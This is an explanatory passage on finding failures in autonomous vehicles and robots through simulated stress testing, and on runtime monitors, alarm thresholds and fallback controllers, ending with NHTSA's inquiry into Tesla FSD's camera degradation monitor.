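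The drawback is that an adversary that has found one way to cause a failure tends to repeat it. Delecki and colleagues developed diffusion-based failure sampling to find a wider range. A diffusion model is a program that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data, and many image generators work this way. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances:

1. Run the simulator with random disturbances and measure how close each run came to failing.
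2. Train the model on the disturbances together with these measurements.
3. Ask the model for disturbances that should bring the system closer to failure, and run them.
4. Tighten the threshold so that only the worst 30% to 50% of the new runs meet it, retrain the model on all runs so far that do, and repeat until the threshold reaches actual failure.

On the lunar lander, 67% of the diffusion model's disturbances caused a failure, compared with 91% for adaptive stress testing. But Delecki and colleagues found that the diffusion model had produced something similar to 88% of the 1,000 genuine failures, and adaptive stress testing only 3%. Each method used 100,000 simulations, far fewer than the 2 billion random runs. The controllers in these experiments followed hand-written rules, so the results don't show how well the method works on learned controllers.

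### Two searches on a commercial truck planner

Most earlier studies of these searches used simple driving programs that are easy to make fail. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. Three of the paper's nine authors work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that helped fund the study. The planner chooses a path using a hierarchy of rules, then refines it mathematically. It isn't a learned controller, but the searches work the same way on both.

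In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. The disturbance is an error in that vehicle's position as perceived by the truck. The errors are normally distributed around zero and grow with distance. Assuming distances are in metres, the standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres when the vehicle is 50 metres ahead. Across the road it is about 0.2 metres. These figures represent the worst errors a sensor specification would allow and were not measured on a real sensor.

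With random errors from this distribution, a simple driver model often used in research collided in 40% of runs. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs. Both searches made it collide:

| Method | Training runs | Collisions in training | Runs after training | Collisions after training | Computing cost per collision after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials | None | None | 2,000 | 0 | No collisions |
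| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 877 | 300 | 284 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 24 | 300 | 9 | $0.52 |

Warner and colleagues emphasise that each search found failures in just 300 runs, but the fairer figure is 1,300, which includes training. Adaptive stress testing also needed tuning, which took roughly another 4,500 runs. With two of the learning rates they tried, only 3% of runs ended in a collision, while nearly all did with the best settings.

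The nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling are arguably more worrying than the 284 from adaptive stress testing, because they involved errors about as likely as ordinary random noise. The adversary in adaptive stress testing used much less likely errors. Reducing its penalty for ending without a collision made its errors more likely, but it then caused collisions less often.

Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have avoided the nine collisions. In four of them, it would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², which it could not do. They attribute the other five to the planner. This distinction is imperfect, because a truck that can't stop in time at the last moment might have avoided the collision by braking earlier.

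### Sorting collisions into groups

Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 300 collisions caused by the trained adversary to find out whether they came from one weakness or many. Each collision has a list of position errors, one for every time step. The analysis finds the patterns over time that account for most of the differences between the lists, so a few numbers, one for each pattern, can summarise a collision. Collisions with similar numbers probably happened in similar ways.

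A clustering program then sorted the collisions into three groups. Errors along the road varied more between collisions than errors across it and seemed to influence the outcome more. The values in the patterns were largest just before impact, so those moments are a sensible place to start looking for the cause.

Warner and colleagues then converted each group back into one typical sequence of errors and replayed it. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried. In a separate check, they moved the other vehicle's cut-in point 5 metres in each direction and ran the trained adversary 100 times at each new position. All 200 runs ended in a collision.

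The groups are useful summaries, but the first three patterns explained only about 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. They also include some by-products of the search. Causing the collision required the truck to perceive the other vehicle too far to the left, but the adversary unnecessarily shifted the perceived position to the right first. An engineer who took the whole sequence literally might look for a sensor fault that swings from right to left, when a steady error to the left could be enough.

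### Using a cheap system to choose expensive tests

A realistic simulator can be slow, and a real robot is slower still and can break. Developers therefore often have a faster but less accurate stand-in, or proxy. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the proxy to decide which tests to run on the target, the system developers care about.

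The program runs a few tests on the target and fits a model to predict how badly the target will do in other scenarios. It then uses the proxy to correct each prediction. For example, if a prediction is based on a handful of similar scenarios that were unusually easy compared with many more proxy runs, the program raises the predicted severity by β times the difference between the proxy's average severity in the larger set and in the handful. It calculates β from how closely the proxy's results follow the model's predictions for the target. If they are unrelated, β is zero and the proxy has no effect on the prediction.

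The program chooses scenarios unlike those already tested, keeps the ones its model predicts will fail, divides these into groups and tests one from each. It refits the model after every batch.

In one experiment, the target was a four-legged robot following speed commands, and the proxy was a simulation of it running a learned policy. The robot was tested 30 times, with 10 tests chosen at random and 20 chosen by the program. About 20% of tests revealed a severe error in following the commands. An earlier method that also combines tests on a proxy and a target found no errors that severe, but Parashar and colleagues repeated the comparison only twice.

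The benefit depends on how closely the proxy's results correlate with the target's. If the correlation is ρ, the correction can remove at most a fraction ρ² of the random variation in the prediction. In a driving experiment, the proxy replayed recorded traffic that didn't react to the car. The correlation in dangerous scenarios was about 0.15, so the correction could remove only about 2% of the variation, and the proxy helped little. In an experiment with real and synthetic road images, the correlation was about 0.5, so the correction could remove up to 25%. With the proxy, the program found failures in 24% of its tests, compared with 14% when it used extra model predictions instead.

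In the same experiment, removing the steps that favour unfamiliar scenarios and spread out each batch raised the share of tests in which the program found failures from 24% to 32%, but the failures were much more alike. Keeping those steps is probably better for a developer who wants to find different faults.

### What test engineers want from a search

Published search methods don't always fit the way companies test. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked 21 practitioners at one car maker about 17 papers, chosen from 1,389 for their relevance to end-to-end driving systems. In these systems, a single learned controller does most or all of the work of turning sensor data into driving commands.

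The practitioners considered most of the methods promising and already use subset simulation. Their main difficulty with it is the number of variables that even a simple traffic scene requires. They doubted the realism of some scenarios generated by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that adaptive stress testing often uses. An adversary rewarded only for making a car break a rule may do so in ways that never happen on a road. They were more interested in a method that calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle, because two versions of the software differ most clearly near that limit. They also recognised one problem from their own work, in which a car partly or completely misses a pedestrian because the colour of the person's clothes blends into the background.

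Some obstacles were practical rather than algorithmic. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers can't freely alter, and its systems can't yet run arbitrary simulations on a large scale. Several methods also chain so many separate programs that they would be hard to add to existing tools.

Of the 17 papers, 16 describe ways to generate dangerous scenarios. Only one addresses how to argue that testing is complete, although practitioners, all from a single company, had rated that among their two most important questions.

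### What a search can get wrong

Some failures occur only in the simulator, where tyres may grip too little or pedestrians may step out in ways that people don't. Developers can filter these out by replaying each failure in a more accurate simulator or on a test track. A simulator can also miss real failures, which is harder to notice. In a robot-arm experiment, Parashar and colleagues found objects that the arm picked up in the proxy simulator but failed to pick up in the target one. Running a simulator longer won't reveal a fault it can't reproduce, just as repeating a scheduled test doesn't improve its coverage.

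The probabilities p(x) may also be wrong. If 1 cyclist in 2,000 tows a trailer at dusk, instead of 1 in 10,000, the true collision rate in the earlier example is five times the estimate. With importance sampling, the engineer can correct the estimate by changing the weight of each collision from 0.0002 to 0.001, without rerunning the simulations. An adversary needs retraining, because a different p(x) can change which failure is most likely.

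The truck study has a related weakness. Its simulated errors average out to zero, but a misaligned camera might place every vehicle half a metre too far to the left for weeks. If the simulated errors are independent from one time step to the next, a long run of errors in the same direction is extremely unlikely in the simulation, although it may be one of the more common faults in a real truck.

A search can find many failures but few distinct faults, because searches tend to find similar failures repeatedly. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) describes this as a general tendency of methods that search for any failure or the worst one. Simple sampling methods can also misrepresent how often each kind of failure occurs. In one driving scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), such a method produced too few of two kinds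 of failure and far too many of a third, which was actually rare. Developers who used those samples to decide which kind to fix first would have chosen the rare one.

Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety. The truck planner completed 2,000 random runs without a collision, but by the rule of three, this shows only that it collides in fewer than about 0.15% of such encounters. Beck and Zuev start by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely, and the same assumption gives almost the same limit here.

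An adversary that finds no failures provides no such limit, because its runs aren't a random sample of road conditions. The planner may be safe, or the adversary may have a poor learning rate. To distinguish these cases, developers can plant known faults in the controller, as Hawkins and Alexander did, and see how many the search finds. If it misses most of them, its failure to find real faults is only weak evidence that the planner is safe.

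### Turning failures into tests and alarms

Once a search finds a failure, developers can save it and rerun it on every later release as a regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned. They need to store the scenario, the sequence of disturbances, the simulator and controller versions, and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers that make a simulation repeat exactly. At the truck study's speed, rerunning 500 saved failures would take one computer about six and a half hours.

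A new release can pass an exact replay of an old failure even though the fault is still there. If the release brakes half a second earlier, for example, the saved errors may arrive at a harmless moment. Developers should also run variations, such as the 5-metre shifts in the truck study, and start a short new search from the old failure. Recording the smallest gap is more informative than recording only a pass or a fail. If the gap shrinks from 3 metres to half a metre between releases, the car has passed both times but has become much less safe in that situation.

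When developers retrain a controller on the failures they found, it may learn to handle those cases but not similar ones. Keeping some failures from each group out of the training data provides a fairer test.

Developers can also search directly for differences between releases. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' review thought that one such method, which looks for scenarios where two versions break different rules, would fit their regression testing. A version of adaptive stress testing tests one system relative to another, and researchers used it to compare ACAS X with the system it was meant to replace.

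Failures in simulation can also suggest when an alarm should go off. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. It fell below 1.5 seconds in 19 of the 300 runs from diffusion-based sampling, and nine of those 19 ended in a collision. An alarm set at that threshold would have gone off 2.24 seconds before impact on average. An alarm based on the braking needed to avoid a collision, with a threshold of 7 m/s², would have given only 0.23 seconds of warning, too little to be useful.

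On a real truck, however, the alarm would have to calculate the time to collision from sensor readings. If it used the same wrong position as the planner, it could go off too late. An alarm that compares the other vehicle's position from two separate sensors would avoid this, and a cumulative sum of the difference could catch a small, steady error to the left. Developers can use the saved collisions to check whether such an alarm would go off in time, but they also have to run it on many hours of ordinary driving to find out how often it would brake unnecessarily.

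## Monitoring learned controllers while they run

Alarms based on simulated collisions cover only the failures that a search has already found. Developers also want to catch failures nobody foresaw, so they add a runtime monitor, a real-time alarm on the learned controller. A formula gave the expected mixed-air temperature for the jammed damper, but no formula gives the correct movement for a robot arm folding a shirt, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs of trouble.

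### Four signs of trouble

An unfamiliar input is one warning sign, because a policy is more likely to go wrong in scenes unlike its training examples. To measure how unusual a scene is, a monitor can use an image-recognition network, which converts each camera image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images. The monitor stores the lists from successful runs, measures how far the current list is from the stored ones, and adds up these distances during the run. If successful runs end with totals between 40 and 60, a robot in an unfamiliar room might pass 60 within seconds.

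In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested three monitors of this kind on simulated robots closing a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three monitors raised an alarm in every successful run. They detected that the box was unusual, which is a poor indicator of whether the policy can close it.

Inconsistent plans are another sign of a fault. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 movements and carries out 8, the second half of the old plan covers the same period as the first half of the new one, so a monitor can compare them. Comparing one plan with the next isn't enough, because many policies choose their movements partly at random. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, one plan may go left and the next right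 even though nothing is wrong.

Agia's method, STAC, therefore generates a batch of plans at each planning step and compares it with the previous batch. If half the plans go left in both batches, the difference is close to zero. If 90% go left in one batch and 90% go right in the next, the difference is large. STAC adds up these differences and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. It can't catch a policy that steadily heads for the wrong place, because consecutive batches are then similar.

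A monitor can also use the controller's internal activity, the intermediate numbers a neural network calculates to produce an action. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested one such monitor, SAFE. For one controller, SAFE averages part of this activity into a list of 1,024 numbers, which a small second network converts into a failure score. Developers train the second network on recorded runs they have labelled as successes or failures.

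The labels affect how early the alarm comes. In a simulated test, Liu and colleagues first labelled every moment of a failed run as a failure. SAFE's balanced accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs it flagged and the share of successful runs it did not flag. But its first alarm came, on average, 93% of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as 100%. With labels that rose gradually from 0 to 1 during each failed run, the alarm came at 64%, and balanced accuracy fell to 69%.

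SAFE needs failed runs, which are scarce when faults are rare, although simulation can supply some. Liu and colleagues also tested six monitors on three simulated tasks left out of training. None had a balanced accuracy above 68%, even with thresholds set from runs of those tasks.

Finally, a monitor can check whether the robot is making progress. The RoboMeter model estimates how much of a task is complete from eight video frames. If successful runs are 40 to 60% complete after 20 seconds, the monitor can raise an alarm when the estimate is only 25%. Liu and colleagues measured balanced accuracies of 74% and 83% for RoboMeter with two simulated policies, but RoboMeter gave some failed runs high progress scores.

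Agia instead used GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images. It received a description of the task, the video so far, the time elapsed and the time limit, and had to classify the run as fine or failing. Given only one image, it classified every successful box-closing run as failing. With the video, it classified 91% of them correctly.

### Setting a threshold from healthy runs

Each of these monitors produces a score and needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Developers collect 99 successful runs, record the highest score in each, and use the 95th smallest of those 99 values as the threshold.

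Suppose the next healthy run takes place under the same mix of conditions. Its highest score is then equally likely to fall into any of 100 places: below all 99 values, between any two neighbours, or above them all. Only 5 of those places are above the 95th value, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. In general, for n healthy runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest value, where

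k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 runs and a 5% target, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest value. With fewer runs, even the highest value is too low to guarantee 5%. Agia had only ten successful calibration runs for a real robot that pushed a chair. Using the highest of those ten values as the threshold guarantees only that false alarms occur in at most 1 run in 11, or about 9%.

The alarm threshold has to be calculated from one value for each whole run. If developers set a separate 5% threshold for each of 20 moments in a run, and the moments were independent, 64% of healthy runs would raise at least one false alarm. When Liu and colleagues tried separate thresholds on part of their monitor, alarms came earlier, but balanced accuracy fell from 74% to 62% on one simulated benchmark. Responding to an alarm from either of two monitors can also raise the false alarm rate from 5%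 to as much as 10%.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that developers might have collected. For the set they actually have, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%.

The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over operating states. Suppose a robot works in low evening sun in 2% of its runs, and the glare pushes the score above the threshold every time. Those runs account for 2 of the permitted 5 percentage points, which leaves room for false alarms in about 3% of the other runs. The threshold meets its target, but staff get an alarm in every evening-sun run and will probably start ignoring these alarms, including any that are real. On average, only about two of the 99 calibration runs would have evening sun, and there is a 14% chance that none would.

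A separate threshold for evening sun would help, as it did for the building alarms. But setting it requires at least 19 healthy runs in that state, which would take about 950 runs to collect in ordinary operation.

Conformal calibration uses only successful runs, so it doesn't limit how many failures a monitor misses. A monitor that ignored the robot and raised an alarm at random on 5% of runs would meet the 5% false-alarm target, but it would catch only 5% of failures. Agia points out that a guarantee on detection would also require failed runs. No such runs exist for a fault that nobody has seen yet.

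### Seven monitors on three robot tasks

Liu and colleagues compared seven monitors on a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. They trained a separate version of the same policy for each task and tested the monitors on 40 runs per task. Their own monitor, ReAP, ran live, but its alarms did not affect the robot. They applied the other six to recordings of those runs, so all seven processed the same runs.

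ReAP has two parts, both trained on successful and failed runs. One scores the current camera images. The other predicts how the robot's planned movements will change the scene, and scores that prediction. ReAP raises an alarm if either score is too high. The second score can, in principle, trigger an alarm before the robot makes a bad movement.

The computing times below include the policy's own 67 milliseconds wherever a monitor depends on the policy's calculations.

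| Monitor | What it uses | Balanced accuracy: cloth | Plates | Cubes | Time per check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Consistency of plans | 61% | 72% | 55% | 224 |
| ACCEL | Uncertainty while generating a plan | 64% | 52% | 53% | 88 |
| RND | Unfamiliarity | 66% | 72% | 70% | 83 |
| LogpZO | Unfamiliarity | 65% | 89% | 63% | 77 |
| FIPER | Unfamiliarity and uncertainty about actions | 51% | 76% | 80% | 225 |
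| SAFE | Internal activity | 69% | 89% | 68% | 67 |
| ReAP | Current images and predicted results | 71% | 90% | 80% | 10 for images, 81 for predictions |

SAFE adds almost no computing time because it uses internal activity that the policy computes anyway. STAC and FIPER are slow because they generate many plans for each check.

ReAP had the best or joint best balanced accuracy on every task, but its developers ran the comparison, and some of the differences are tiny. If the test runs failed at the policy's usual rate, the plate task included about ten failures. Catching one more would raise a detector's balanced accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the data are too limited to rank ReAP, LogpZO and SAFE on that task.

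The differences between tasks are more informative. FIPER did no better than chance on the cloth task but tied for first on the cube task. STAC's balanced accuracy was above 90% on a simulated pushing task in Agia's tests, but only 55 to 72% here, where it monitored a different kind of policy. Developers should therefore test a monitor on their own controller and task before relying on it.

Liu and colleagues report detection times only for simulated tasks. Across four settings, ReAP's first alarm came 41% of the way through a failed run on average, again counting missed failures as 100%. In one of those settings, a monitor called Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm after only 16% of the run, but it also raised false alarms in about 93% of successful runs.

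For the real tasks, a second published score gives less credit for a caught failure the later the alarm comes, so it can be used to estimate detection times. When ReAP caught a failure, the alarm came on average roughly 16 to 21% of the way through the run for plates, 16 to 27% for cubes and 22 to 52% for cloth.

### When only one run in a thousand fails

The policies in this comparison succeeded in 60% of runs with cloth, 75% with plates and 50% with cubes. Failures this frequent make a monitor easy to test, since 40 runs contain 10 to 20 of them. But a controller in commercial service should fail far less often, so a larger share of alarms would be false if the monitor's error rates stayed the same.

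Take a monitor that catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of successful runs alone (its specificity). Its balanced accuracy is 90%, as good as the best result in the comparison. Over 100,000 runs, it would perform like this:

| Runs that fail | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 4 | 22,500 | 7,500 | 75% |
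| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

If 1 run in 1,000 fails, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09%, with no loss of sensitivity, for half the alarms to be true. Setting a threshold for that rate by conformal calibration takes at least 1,100 healthy runs, but the largest calibration set for any of the three real tasks had 50.

### Pairing a fast monitor with a slow one

Agia combined STAC with the video check by GPT-4o in a system called Sentinel, which raises an alarm if either of them does. STAC handles erratic movements, which can knock things over and need a quick response. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled or drifted away from its task. (Agia's tests used a model from 2024, so a newer one might be faster or more accurate.)

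The combination helped most where STAC alone missed many failures. In simulated runs where the policy mainly failed by making no progress, STAC caught 44% of failures and Sentinel caught 93%, while the false alarm rate rose by 7%. In the box-closing test, where failures were mostly erratic, STAC caught 99%. Adding the video check raised that to 100% but also raised false alarms from 6% to 13% of successful runs, so overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

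Agia also tested Sentinel on the real chair-pushing robot, with ten successful runs and ten failed ones:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| GPT-4o with video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Sentinel | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

A monitor that catches ten failures out of ten could still miss up to about a quarter of failures in the long run. One false alarm in ten successful runs is the same rate as in the table above, where fewer than 1% of alarms were true once failures became rare.

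### What an alarm should trigger

The number of false alarms an owner can accept depends on their consequences. The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the system. A robot arm can usually pause over a table with little harm, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

Another response is to call a person, but that person needs time to understand the situation and can misjudge it, as Waymo's remote assistant did with the school bus in Austin. With 111 false alarms for each true one, the person will also come to expect that nothing is wrong.

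A third option is to switch to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers can verify. In the Simplex arrangement, the learned controller normally runs the process, and separate logic switches to the simple controller before the process reaches a state from which the simple controller could no longer recover. This logic needs only the state of the process and a limit on how fast that state can get worse. It can contain a fault that nobody has ever seen because it doesn't rely on evaluating the learned controller's decisions.

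Cooling a data centre suits this arrangement well, because temperatures change slowly and a safe fallback exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that the air entering the servers must stay below 32 °C. A learned controller adjusts the fans and chilled water to save electricity, and the fallback runs all the cooling at full power. After a switch, full cooling takes four minutes to have an effect, and the air can warm by at most 0.5 °C a minute in the meantime, or 2 °C in all. If the logic checks the temperature once a minute, the air can warm by another 0.5 °C between checks. The logic therefore has to switch at

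32 − 2 − 0.5 = 29.5 °C

Below 29.5 °C, the learned controller can take any action. Even if it turns the fans down in a heatwave because its training data contained no heatwaves, the servers stay below 32 °C.

A false alarm costs little in a data centre. If false alarms keep the fallback running for an hour a day, the owner loses about 4% of the electricity savings. A monitor could therefore be worth using there even if nearly all its alarms were false, although it would be useless if an engineer had to respond to every alarm.

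The fallback may go unused for months, so someone has to test full cooling on a schedule. Otherwise, a seized pump could go unnoticed until it is needed. The switching logic should also have its own temperature sensor. If it shared the controller's sensor, a reading 3 °C too low would affect both.

The 29.5 °C setting can also become a fault without anyone changing it, as the relay setting at Niagara did. If the owner installs denser servers that warm the air by 1 °C a minute, the air could reach 34.5 °C before full cooling takes effect. The correct setting would then be 27 °C.

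The logic also won't catch a learned controller that wastes electricity while keeping the temperature safe. Catching this requires an ordinary alarm on power use or a review of the records.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car, but the driver is the fallback and has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies on cameras alone, so when Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, it added a runtime monitor that it calls a degradation detection system. The monitor is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

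NHTSA opened an inquiry into this monitor in October 2024, after four crashes, and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest the problem may be real and significant. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes the analysis as still under way in October 2026 and covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

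By March, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

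Impaired vision is hard for a camera system to detect from its own output. A camera pointed into fog is working normally, so it passes a self-test. If the fog hides a stopped car, the software reports no car ahead, just as it would on an empty road. A radar could reveal the error by detecting the stopped car, but a vehicle with only cameras has to infer the problem from the images.

The warning also has to come early enough for the driver to act on it. At 65 mph, a car covers 29 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car travels about 104 metres before it stops. To avoid a stationary obstacle by braking alone, the driver therefore needs the alert at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at 65 mph.

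Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency also suspects that there were more crashes than it has counted, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently.

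NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, asks which conditions the monitor can't recognise. For those it can, the request asks how long the monitor takes to recognise them after they come into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD hands over control. It also asks about a technique that Tesla described to investors in April 2025 as eliminating the effect of glare on its cameras, including which cars have it and how Tesla tested it.

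The letter also requests monthly mileage for each driving mode. Miles driven in glare, fog or dust would be a better denominator, just as encounters with stopped school buses were more useful than Waymo's total mileage. But Tesla can count those miles only if it can detect poor visibility, and if it uses the monitor under investigation to do so, the count will omit miles where the monitor failed to detect it.
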